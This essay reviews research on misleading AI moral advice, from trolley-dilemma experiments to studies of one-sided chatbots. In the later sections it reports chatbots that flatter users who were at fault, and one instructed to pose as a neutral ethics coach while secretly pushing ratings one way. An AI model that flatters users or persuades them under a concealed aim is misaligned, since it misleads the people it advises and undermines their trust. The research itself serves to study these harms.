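# AI-generated misleading arguments on moral and philosophical questions

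## What makes an argument misleading when the question has no agreed answer?

A chatbot is a language model, an AI system trained on text, that people can converse with. People ask chatbots moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague's dishonesty or how much they owe a difficult parent. A chatbot can write a fluent answer to such a question, and usually an equally fluent one for the opposite side. Readers' judgments shift towards the answers they get, so it matters how well they can resist misleading arguments, but it is not obvious what "misleading" means on moral questions.

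If a chatbot argues that the Sun orbits the Earth, the argument misleads everyone it convinces, because its conclusion is false. A factual question like this has a ground truth, meaning an agreed correct answer against which researchers can score responses. People almost all agree on some normative questions, which are about what is right, good or reasonable, but the contested ones have no ground truth in this sense. Many philosophers think these questions still have true answers, but nobody can produce an answer key that all sides would accept.

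### The switch and the bridge

The standard examples are two short cases about a runaway trolley. In the switch dilemma, a bystander can divert a trolley heading for five people onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the bridge dilemma, the bystander stands on a footbridge next to a large man and can stop the trolley only by pushing him in front of it, which would kill him and save the five.

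In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Philippa Foot (1967) compared the driver of a runaway tram, who can steer towards five workmen or towards one, with a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by having an innocent man executed. In both cases one person would die instead of five, yet most of us think the driver should steer towards the one and are appalled at the idea of the judge having the man executed. Foot's explanation was that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few as possible, whereas the judge would be injuring one man to help five others.

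Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a passer-by at a switch. A passer-by who does nothing injures nobody and merely fails to help the five, so on Foot's account he should leave the switch alone. Thomson thought he was allowed to throw it, so Foot's explanation could not be right as it stood. She compared this case with the footbridge, where the numbers are the same but everybody she asked said that one may not push the man.

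The New Statesman (2025) gives the usual summary, that most people would pull the lever and most believe it would be wrong to topple the man. The largest survey supports the first claim better than the second. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 people. Averaged over countries, 81% would sacrifice the one person at the switch and 51% would do so on the bridge. The respondents were volunteers on a popular website, and roughly a third of them were young, college-educated men, so 51% is a poor estimate for any whole population. But the survey also cites evidence that acceptance of the push has been rising for decades. Whether a majority rejects the push seems to depend on who is asked, but the ranking is more reliable, since respondents in all 42 countries accepted the sacrifice more readily at the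 switch than on the bridge.

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences for everyone's well-being. They tend to favour the sacrifice in both dilemmas because one death is better than five. Kantian ethics starts from Immanuel Kant's demand that one treat a person "always as an end and never as a means only", and whoever pushes the man off the bridge is using his body as a brake. The switch is harder for a Kantian to judge, so Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, call it the more ambiguous case. Thomson suggested distinguishing the two cases by imagining that the one person vanishes just before the bystander acts. If the rescue then fails, the bystander was using that person. The rescue fails on the bridge because nothing is left to stop the trolley, but it still works at the switch, and nobody dies.

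The utilitarian and Kantian positions both face cases that their holders find uncomfortable. Thomson describes a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up one healthy visitor for his organs. As at the switch, one death would save five, but everyone she asked said the surgeon may not do it, which is awkward for a utilitarian. Against the Kantian test, she imagines that the side track loops back to the five, so that only the body of the one workman on it keeps the trolley from reaching them. The bystander now needs the workman and, by the test, is using him, but it is hard to believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference.

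Thomson proposed that a bystander may redirect an existing threat from many people to fewer, as long as the means he uses don't themselves violate anyone's rights. Turning a trolley violates nobody's rights, but shoving a man violates his, even if he comes to no harm. A later paper, *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, grants that every solution is controversial and reports that Thomson came to think she had been wrong to reject Foot's solution. According to Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe*, one of the larger shifts in opinion among philosophers who answered both a 2009 and a 2020 survey of their profession was towards not throwing the switch.

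If someone reads a chatbot's argument and decides that one should push the man, or that one shouldn't, a researcher can't mark either conclusion as a mistake. If something has gone wrong, the problem must be in the argument itself or in how the person came to read that argument rather than another.

### Four ways to mislead whatever the right conclusion is

An argument can mislead when the chatbot's choice of side is arbitrary. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Krügel and his co-authors asked it, in various wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It answered for or against the sacrifice at random, so two users asking essentially the same question could get opposite advice. Each answer might be good on its own, but readers naturally treat a recommendation as a sign of where the better reasons lie, and a randomly chosen one gives them almost no information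 about that.

An argument can also mislead by what it leaves out, even if every sentence in it is true. A model asked about the bridge might dwell on the five lives and the five grieving families and never mention the man's claim not to be thrown to his death. A slanted argument like this presents only the considerations for one side, either because someone instructed the model to write it that way or because the model tends to. It misleads when readers take it for a survey of the relevant considerations, as people who ask a chatbot for advice often will. Slant from a barrister is not deceptive in this way, because people expect it and allow for it.

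An argument can also mislead through bad reasoning. In "Most people would throw the switch, therefore throwing it is right", the conclusion doesn't follow, and people can see this whether or not they would throw the switch. People may disagree about whether other arguments are flawed. Suppose a model argues that pushing must be right because throwing the switch is right and the same number of people live and die in both cases. That follows only if the numbers are all that matters, which a utilitarian would accept and a Kantian would not. It seems safer to test whether people notice bad reasoning using only errors that both would recognise.

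Polished moral language does little to help readers spot misleading arguments. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 language models and found that their answers overwhelmingly sounded like the two highest stages on a standard scale of moral development, but in some of the models the stated justification did not match the chosen action.

Finally, a factual premise can be false, as when a model argues that parents ought to refuse the measles vaccine for their child because it causes autism. This is a kind of unsound argument, but it deserves separate treatment because anyone can check the premise without taking a moral position. The conclusion could still be true, since there might be a better argument for it, but the reader has been given a bad reason to believe it.

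All of this assumes that people can judge an argument apart from its conclusion, and some evidence suggests they can. *MoReBench* (2025) is a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas for testing language models, chosen because they allow several defensible conclusions. For each dilemma, experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning. More than a third of the criteria concern identifying the relevant considerations, and about a quarter concern weighing them. To check that the criteria did not favour one side, one group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for one conclusion in each of 30 dilemmas, and another group did the same for the opposite conclusion. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, not a statistically significant difference. With only 30 dilemmas, the test could have missed a modest bias, but probably not a large one.

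A reader can use criteria like these to find omissions and faulty steps, but not to tell whether the choice of which side an answer takes was arbitrary. The criteria apply to one answer at a time, and arbitrariness only shows when someone compares two answers to the same question.

### Why anyone would mislead people on purpose

Resistance is how little a misleading argument changes a person's judgment. To measure it, researchers have to expose people to misleading arguments. A stress test is a trial in which they do this deliberately, to see whether people resist the arguments or whether a safeguard helps them resist, such as a warning label or a short lesson in noticing what an argument leaves out.

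Testing a safeguard only on sound moral advice doesn't show whether it makes users think more carefully. For example, a company might add a line under every moral answer from its chatbot, asking users to think it over before they agree. If the company tested this on balanced, well-reasoned answers and most users agreed, it couldn't tell whether they had considered the reasons and found them good or had skipped the line and agreed out of habit. The two groups would respond differently only to answers they ought to doubt.

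Researchers who study factual decisions have already encountered this problem. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review work on whether people can tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. They point out that people who follow every suggestion from an accurate system will perform well even if they are merely complying. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), in which the AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials, therefore measures separately how often people follow correct advice and how often they override wrong advice.

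A hypothetical example shows why the separate count matters. If the advice is again correct 75% of the time and each decision is between two options, a user who follows all of it decides correctly 75% of the time. A second, more discerning user follows 80% of the good advice and rejects half of the bad, and so decides correctly in 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 72.5% of cases. The first user gets the higher overall score. The second user's better judgment shows only in the trials with bad advice, where the second user is right half the time and the first is never right.

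For a contested moral question, researchers can't sort trials by whether the conclusion was correct. They can still build arguments that mislead in one of the four ways above and compare how different groups of people respond, though they need to score the responses carefully. High resistance to misleading arguments isn't good in itself, because a person who never changes their mind would resist every misleading argument and every good one too.

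### Deference and being moved by reasons

A person can come to agree with a chatbot by weighing the reasons it gives or by deferring to it, which means adopting a view because the adviser holds it. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) illustrates the difference with a friend who says that the bike you want would be a terrible buy. If you drop the idea because your friend said so, you have deferred. But suppose your friend reminds you that you only need a bike for five flat, paved miles to work, and that this one is an expensive mountain bike built for riding downhill. Now you can see for yourself that it is the wrong bike, and you would have seen it just as well if a stranger had made the point. Reasons and deference can also combine, as when you find the reasons fairly good but need your trust in your friend to be convinced.

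Philosophers disagree about whether deferring on moral questions is a fault, but someone who simply defers to a chatbot is exposed to all four kinds of misleading argument because they never examine the reasons. Weighing the reasons protects against some kinds better than others. A careful reader has a decent chance of catching a conclusion that doesn't follow. They will miss a false factual premise unless they happen to know better or look it up, and they can weigh a consideration the chatbot left out only if they think of it themselves. Careful weighing may do very little when the chatbot's choice of side is arbitrary, because a reader who finds a good argument for pushing the man convincing on its merits might have been just as convinced by the argument against.

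## Does inconsistent advice from a chatbot change moral judgments?

Inconsistent advice, like the opposite answers ChatGPT gave to the trolley question in 2022, only does harm if people follow it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested whether they do. Their study was published as *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*.

### The experiment

The researchers questioned ChatGPT on 14 December 2022, starting a new conversation for each question so that no answer could depend on an earlier one. They kept three replies that argued for the sacrifice and three that argued against it. They describe the arguments as well phrased but not particularly deep.

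A week later they recruited 1,851 US residents online and paid each of them $1.25 for about five minutes. Each participant read either the switch dilemma or the bridge dilemma, along with one of the six answers. The researchers attributed the answer to ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot", for some participants, and attributed the same text to a "moral advisor" for the others, with every mention of ChatGPT removed. They randomly assigned people to the 24 conditions (2 dilemmas × 2 sides × 2 sources × 3 versions of the advice). Participants then said whether sacrificing the one person was the right thing to do.

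After the experiment, participants answered two multiple-choice questions about who had advised them and which side the advice supported. The researchers analysed only the 767 people (41%) who got both right, as they had said in advance they would.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) found in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* that the majority view on the bridge dilemma depended on which argument people read. When the advice was attributed to ChatGPT, 63% of those who read an argument for pushing the man thought it right to push him, compared with 25% of those who read an argument against. When it was attributed to a moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%.

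Advice also shifted judgments in the switch dilemma, but apparently by less. The 2023 article compares the groups with a z statistic, roughly an effect's size divided by its margin of uncertainty. With ChatGPT as the named source, z was 5.37 in the bridge dilemma and 3.76 in the switch dilemma. With the moral advisor, it was 9.94 and 3.74. All four effects are too large to explain by chance.

### What the comparison leaves open

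Everyone in the experiment received advice before judging. The 38-point gap between 63% and 25% compares two groups that heard opposite arguments, so it doesn't show how much effect each argument had. If 25% of these people would have accepted the push without advice, only the argument for pushing had any effect. If 44% would have, each argument shifted the acceptance rate by 19 points.

The exclusions are a bigger problem. The researchers dropped 59% of participants because of answers they gave after reading the advice and making their judgment. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but the exclusions may undo this if the advice, or people's reaction to it, affects who stays in. Announcing the rule in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever exclusions suit them, but it doesn't reduce this bias.

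The excluded people may not have read the text. In that case, the 38-point gap could be accurate for people who pay attention, but it would overstate the effect on everyone who saw the advice. If the advice had no effect on the 59% who were excluded, and the researchers excluded equal shares from each group, the gap among all participants would be 0.41 × 38, or about 16 points. The moral advisor's 55-point gap would likewise shrink to about 23. A 16-point gap would still be a real effect, since with about 230 recruits in each group it would be more than three times its standard error.

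But the effect could be smaller than 16 points, because people may remember advice better when they agree with it. Suppose that the advice has no effect, that 40 out of 100 people in each group favour pushing, and that people identify the advice correctly 60% of the time if it matches their own judgment and 30% of the time if it doesn't. Of the group that read the argument for pushing, 24 supporters and 18 opponents of the push would remain, so 57% of those analysed would favour it. Of the other group, 12 supporters and 36 opponents would remain, so 25% would favour it. The exclusions alone would have produced a gap of 32 points. These memory rates are invented, and nobody knows whether anything like this happened, but an analysis of all 1,851 judgments would largely settle the question. The same team later found a similar gap on the bridge in a second American sample, but they applied the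 same exclusion rule.

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, at least partly avoided both problems. Of 111 people in Japan who judged without advice, 50.5% accepted the sacrifice at the switch and 22.5% on the bridge. Another 1,814 people each faced one of four decisions, two of them the trolley dilemmas, with advice from either ChatGPT or an expert. Ikeda had asked GPT-4, a later model behind ChatGPT, to argue for each side, and chose arguments that eight students had rated about equally persuasive. The analysis included all 1,814 people.

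In the switch dilemma, judgments moved in the direction of the advice, whichever source Ikeda named, but in the bridge dilemma the advice had no detectable effect (p = 0.306). The American study found the reverse pattern, with a larger effect in the bridge dilemma. With roughly 100 people in each condition, Ikeda would probably have detected a 38-point gap in the bridge dilemma, so the two sets of results really do conflict.

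Ikeda suggests that logical advice may do little to overcome people's revulsion at pushing someone, and that Japanese participants may be especially hard to persuade. The studies' different treatment of inattentive participants could also explain part of the disagreement. Ikeda's no-advice group is an imperfect comparison too, because it answered a few weeks earlier and made all four decisions in one sitting. Still, studies in two countries, including one that excluded nobody, now support the influence of advice in the switch dilemma, while the larger and better-known effect in the bridge dilemma is less certain.

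### Do newer models still contradict themselves?

In their follow-up paper, Krügel and colleagues write that ChatGPT now reliably recognises the trolley dilemma and no longer advises for or against the sacrifice. But OpenAI's models took sides again when Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) demanded a yes or a no. For *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, they sent the same question about the lever 1,000 times to each of two models. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, and mostly evaded the question otherwise. So two users could send it the same question and get opposite advice, much as in 2022.

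The other model, o1-mini, which spends longer working through a problem before responding, answered yes in 99.2% of cases. Its advice on the switch dilemma was consistent, but consistency has its own drawback if the advice is slanted. A model that always gives the utilitarian answer pushes every user the same way, whereas random advice pushes users in different directions.

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with different wordings. The original prompt named the trolley problem without describing it, and GPT-4o answered yes to "Should I pull the lever?" 14% of the time. It answered yes every time when Himmelreich described the case in full and asked the same question, and 99% of the time when he asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. In the bridge case, the smaller GPT-4o-mini went from 7% yes to 92% when the question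 changed from "should I" to "is it morally permissible".

The two answers about the bridge don't strictly contradict each other, because an act can be permissible without being what one should do. Most of GPT-4o's replies to the original lever question were refusals or evasions, so a user was more likely to get no advice than contrary advice. Himmelreich accidentally found clearer evidence of inconsistency. Given the same prompt, the same version of GPT-4o answered yes 30% of the time on 5 March and 14% of the time nine days later.

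As Krügel and colleagues themselves point out, it is easy to train a chatbot to handle the trolley dilemma carefully, but everyday dilemmas are too varied and subtle for that. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, tested four models on more realistic cases, some of them adapted from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates one of their findings with a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. You could ask a chatbot either of two questions:

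- Do you leave the meeting to go and help?
- Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?

A chatbot that answers "no" to the first question is advising you to stay on the call. If it also answers "no" to the second, it is advising you to go and help. The situation is the same in both cases, so the advice depends only on the wording. Cheung and her co-authors compared how often people and models favoured an action under the two wordings. According to 404 Media, the difference averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

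The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people do. When the altruistic option was to leave things as they were, the models chose it 99.25% of the time on average, but when it required action, they chose it only about half the time. People chose it about half the time either way. So a model might advise someone to stay in a job they hate because the job helps others, and the advice would look altruistic even though much of it reflects a bias towards inaction.

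Both biases may come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed them strongly, but the version without this training did not. Maier told Dolan that the study did not examine how users react to the advice, so its results do not show how far the biases sway people.

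*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten newer models in more detail, with 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Huang asked models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it, while varying the order and labels of the answers. With its extended reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an apparent bias towards "no" of 0.91, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible. Most of this bias was towards the word "no" itself, and the rest was towards whichever option came last. GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no bias when it had to answer yes or no. But with neutral labels such as A and B, and its reasoning set to the minimum, it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed.

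Every model showed at least one bias of this sort, although Claude Opus 5's were all small at maximum reasoning. The biases mattered most on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided and largely disappeared where it had a settled view. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" can affect a model's judgments. Telling a model which ethical theory to follow doesn't seem to be enough to make it consistent. *Incoherent by Design?* reports significant inconsistency across nearly identical scenarios in a 2026 test of several models instructed to keep to one theory.

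Ordinary users rarely insist on a one-word answer, so these tests may exaggerate how inconsistent the advice is in practice. When Huang let models reply in their own words, they took a side in 97.5% of cases, and their positions across the dilemmas closely matched their answers on rating scales. This suggests the models have fairly stable leanings despite the yes-no bias. But Huang never varied the wording of the dilemmas, and real users describe the same conflict in different ways.

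In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models who was at fault in 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum and in altered versions of those posts. Altering an irrelevant detail, or adding or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of the verdicts, about the rate expected from the models' inconsistency on identical text. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%.

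In one post, a man said he had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea because caffeine often gave her severe anxiety. He ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, and three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. The new ending might reflect his attitude, but what he had done was the same in both versions.

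How the researchers asked for a verdict mattered even more than how they told the story. When they gave models only the story, without an instruction to judge or a list of verdicts, the outcome changed in 55% of cases. The share of replies that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Some of these changes probably reflect the difficulty of sorting free replies into categories, since two human annotators agreed on only 66% of the replies. But the drop in blame is large, and a bare story is close to what someone seeking advice about a quarrel would send a chatbot.

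Developers can reduce some of this inconsistency without making the advice much better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on moral arguments that it had scored itself. In highly ambiguous cases, the training reduced how often reversing the order of the options flipped the model's verdict, from 14.3% to 6.6%. A separate test measured whether the model takes the side of whoever is telling the story. It sided with both parties to the same conflict 45.3% of the time before the training and 44.0% after. If two partners each described their argument to such a chatbot, it might well tell both of them that they were right, and neither would see the other's answer.

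## What happens when a model argues for one side, and does the effect last?

In the trolley experiments by Krügel and Ikeda, people read one short answer and gave one judgment. A consistent slant could have a larger effect than a single answer on someone who talks to the same chatbot for months, and the effect could outlast the conversation. In several newer experiments, people discuss moral cases with a model that argues for one side, and in two of these, the same people answer questions again two weeks later.

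### Twenty dilemmas with a one-sided model

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o. They instructed one to argue from utilitarian principles and the other from deontology, the view that some moral rules hold even when breaking them would lead to better results.

In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the chatbots, and the person discussed each dilemma with it before judging that dilemma again. Two weeks after that, everyone judged the dilemmas a third time, alone.

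The researchers scored the answers by process dissociation, a method that Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. In cases like the bridge dilemma, it separates two attitudes that can lead to the same answer. Someone who approves of pushing the man may care a great deal about the five, or may just not mind killing very much.

The method therefore uses two kinds of dilemma, with ten of each. In an "incongruent" dilemma, a harmful act has the better overall result, so utilitarians and deontologists disagree about it. In a "congruent" dilemma, a similar harm achieves too little to be worth it, so both reject it. A congruent version of the bridge dilemma might be one where pushing the man only saves the five from bruises.

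The method assumes that a person's answer follows the consequences with probability U. When it doesn't, it follows the rule against harm with probability D. When neither applies, the person accepts the harm. On these assumptions, a person rejects the harm in a share U + (1 − U) × D of congruent dilemmas, and in a share (1 − U) × D of incongruent ones. Writing *c* for the first share and *i* for the second, and solving for U and D, gives the two formulas:

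U = *c* − *i*

D = *i* / (1 − U)

Suppose Ana and Ben each reject the harm in 4 of the 10 incongruent dilemmas. Ana rejects it in 9 of the 10 congruent ones, and Ben in only 5. Ana's utilitarian score is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and her deontological score is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Ben's scores are 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44. They would look equally utilitarian on ordinary trolley problems, but Ben also accepts half of the pointless harms.

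A weakness of the deontological score is that someone who answers "no" to all 20 dilemmas gets U = 0 and D = 1, the highest possible score, whether they hold strict principles or just dislike saying yes.

The two groups had almost the same scores before the conversations. Afterwards, the group with the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on D than the other group, and the group with the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.98 higher on U. At these gaps, a randomly chosen member of the higher-scoring group outscores a randomly chosen member of the other about three times in four. Two weeks later, the gaps had shrunk to 0.53 on D and 0.73 on U, and the corresponding chances were about 65% and 70%.

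Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight. Going by the average scores they report, the gap in utilitarian scores shrank to about four-fifths of its original size, and the gap in deontological scores to less than three-fifths. Both gaps were still statistically significant after two weeks without the chatbot, so participants weren't merely being agreeable in the moment.

The researchers go further and say that people internalised the arguments. The study can't establish this, because it used the same dilemmas on all three occasions. Someone might remember deciding that a particular act was wrong without becoming more deontological in general. A few new dilemmas in the last round would have helped to distinguish memory of earlier answers from a broader change in moral views.

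### From dilemmas to policies

The first study had no group that judged without a chatbot, so it couldn't cleanly separate the two chatbots' effects. The second study, with 274 American participants, included such a group. Compared with that group, participants who talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on D and 0.75 lower on U. Those who talked to the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.67 higher on U and about the same on D.

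All the participants then used seven-point scales to rate 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed. These included a right to abortion, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership, the death penalty and the torture of terrorists.

Lyu and colleagues estimated the chatbots' indirect effects on these ratings by multiplying how much a chatbot changed a moral score by how closely that score tracked agreement with a policy. The deontological chatbot, through its effect on the deontological score, lowered agreement with ten of the 11 policies by between 0.22 and 0.52 points, and lowered willingness to vote for each of the 11. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant indirect effect on any of them.

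This is weaker evidence than the shifts in the moral scores. The researchers randomised who got which chatbot, but they couldn't randomise the link between moral scores and policy views. For example, religious people might score higher on D and also oppose abortion, in which case briefly raising someone's D score might not change their view of abortion. An indirect effect can also be significant even when the groups' average policy ratings hardly differ, and the article's main text reports the indirect effects without those averages.

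The estimated effect also has the same sign for abortion rights and the death penalty, and for gun bans and torture, which is odd because these policies don't usually share opponents. The researchers argue that deontological thinking makes people wary of endorsing any change that might violate a moral rule, so they prefer to keep things as they are. But a deontologist rejects the harm in both kinds of dilemma, so the deontological chatbot presumably argued for "no" in all 20, and its users may simply have got used to saying no.

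### Did either chatbot mislead anyone?

Utilitarianism and deontology both have able defenders, and there is no evidence in the study that the chatbots argued for them badly. One could even see the first study as a kind of moral education, because each group's score rose for the theory it heard about, with no detectable fall in its score for the other. People may have learned to notice a consideration they used to neglect.

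I think this is too generous as a description of what happened, for two reasons.

The two groups started with similar views and ended far apart, and the only systematic difference between them was which chatbot the researchers had assigned. When the theories conflict, they give opposite answers to the same dilemma, and at most one can be right. The choice of side was therefore arbitrary in the same way as ChatGPT's answers in 2022.

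Each participant heard one side of a long-running debate, up to 20 times. One-sided arguments mislead people who take the chatbot for an impartial adviser. In the second study, the deontological chatbot also left people less responsive to consequences than those who judged alone, so it seems to have done more than add a consideration they had neglected.

### Five minutes with a chatbot that hid its aim

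The deception is plainer in an experiment reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. In another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

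For each of eight acts, participants rated the act, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the act again. Four of the conversations were about the act, and the other four were about something neutral, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

The chatbot tried to lower a participant's first rating if it was above 5 and raise it if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. It was instructed to make people stricter by bringing up things like foreseeable harm and the number of people affected, and more lenient by bringing up motives, pressures and the chance of putting things right. Its instructions also described it as a neutral ethics coach and barred it from revealing which way it was pushing. Participants found it about as likeable and convincing as the chatbot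 that discussed pets.

The average ratings were as follows. The first row has fewer people because 21 of the 47 never gave a rating below 5 to any act they discussed.

| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed towards leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

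Ratings would tend to move this way even without persuasion. When someone rates an act 8, the number partly reflects a settled view and partly something temporary, such as their mood or how they pictured the scene. The temporary part is unlikely to recur, so very high ratings tend to be lower the next time, and very low ones higher. This is called regression to the mean, and the chatbot's rule pushed every rating in the direction that regression would move it.

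The neutral conversations don't solve the problem as they stand, because their average combines high and low first ratings, so any falls and rises would largely cancel out.

Regression to the mean could be large enough to matter. Suppose that ratings average 6, close to the 6.06 that Teng and colleagues report for first ratings, and that a person's ratings of the same act two weeks apart correlate at 0.5. On average, the second rating would then be half as far from 6 as the first. Ratings of 7.48 would fall to 6.74 and ratings of 3.19 would rise to 4.60, even without a chatbot. The actual averages after two weeks were 6.81 and 4.67. The correlation is a guess, and if it is higher, more of the change could be due to the chatbot.

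The researchers checked for regression to the mean by splitting the neutral conversations into acts first rated above 5 and acts first rated below 5. Neither set of ratings changed detectably, but ratings did change when the chatbot tried to shift them. The difference from the neutral conversations was significant in both directions, though only just for leniency (p = 0.045, against 0.008 for strictness). Regression should also be small over five minutes, because people remember the rating they just gave, so the chatbot probably did have an immediate effect.

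The check gives less support to the claim that the effect lasted over the following two weeks. In the neutral condition, acts first rated above 5 got lower ratings after two weeks, as expected from regression to the mean, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed roughly the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But because the neutral ratings fell towards the ones the chatbot had lowered, the gap between them was shrinking.

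To see whether any of the gap remained, we would need to compare the total change from the first rating to the last in both conditions, with the neutral acts split in the same way. The researchers don't report this comparison. Their overall index of persuasion was still higher than in the neutral condition after two weeks (p = 0.043, with two outliers removed), but it doesn't split the neutral acts, so regression to the mean could explain the difference. The chatbot may have had a lasting effect, but this experiment doesn't establish one.

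There is no good evidence for the article's further claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. The average ratings moved a little further in the chatbot's direction, by 0.23 points for strictness and 0.17 for leniency, but neither change was statistically significant. Ratings after the neutral conversations fell by 0.17 points over the same period.

Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, and these ratings changed less consistently. The chatbot's overall effect on them was modest right after the conversation and undetectable two weeks later. Its instructions were about immorality rather than punishment, so these results may show only that the persuasion was narrow.

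### Changing sides after a counterargument

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, tested whether people would abandon a judgment they had already made. They asked 130 people in Japan (56 students and 74 people aged 65 or over) to judge the switch and bridge dilemmas on a six-point scale. An experimenter then reminded each person of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing an argument against it. The participants read the argument aloud and judged the dilemma again.

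In the switch dilemma, 32% moved from one side of the scale to the other, and in the bridge dilemma 37% did. The researchers had expected fewer reversals in the bridge dilemma, where people's feelings are stronger, but the difference between the dilemmas was not significant. This result fits poorly with Ikeda's suggestion that advice had no detectable effect in the bridge dilemma in Japan because people are revolted by pushing someone.

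People were more likely to change sides if they had found the dilemma difficult or, in the switch dilemma, if they had little confidence in their first answer. General trust in AI made no detectable difference. Older people changed sides more often than students in both the switch dilemma (39% vs. 23%) and the bridge dilemma (41% vs. 32%), but the overall age difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). In the bridge dilemma, older people who changed sides scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests than those who didn't. Age is hard to separate from familiarity with language models, since 84% of the students had used one before, compared with only 12% of the older group.

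All 130 participants received a counterargument, so the study can't show how many would have changed sides if they had simply been asked the question again. Someone who first answered "somewhat appropriate" had to move only one point to count as a reversal. People who found the question hard and weren't sure of their answer reversed most often, but they are also the most likely to waver without any argument. Participants may also have felt they ought to reconsider because an experimenter reminded them of their answer and asked them to read out the case against it. The counterarguments probably caused some of the reversals, but the rates of 32% and 37% probably overstate their effect.

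Nor is a reversal necessarily a failure of resistance. Tamura and colleagues point out that their design can't distinguish undue persuasion from sensible updating.

### Flattering advice

In all these experiments, researchers told the model which side to take. Chatbots also have slants that nobody requested, including a tendency to side with the user, which is a form of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery).

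Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's actions in 39% of cases, and the models' average rate was 48% higher, which apparently means 48 percentage points. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum about quarrels in which the community had judged the writer to be at fault. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Because the posts were selected so that the human rate was 0%, some disagreement was inevitable, but 51% is far more than one would expect from a few borderline cases.

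The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up either to take their side or not.

Participants who got the flattering replies thought they were more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined quarrels and by 1.04 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined quarrels and by 0.49 in the real ones. The effects were smallest in the real quarrels, perhaps because people know much more about their own than they can learn about an imagined one from a short description.

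As in the trolley experiments, these results compare people who heard opposite sides. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval. So flattery may have made people more self-righteous, criticism may have made them humbler, or both. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who had been at fault, and the researchers had set the chatbot's attitude before participants described what happened. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and for them the critical chatbot would have been the misleading one.

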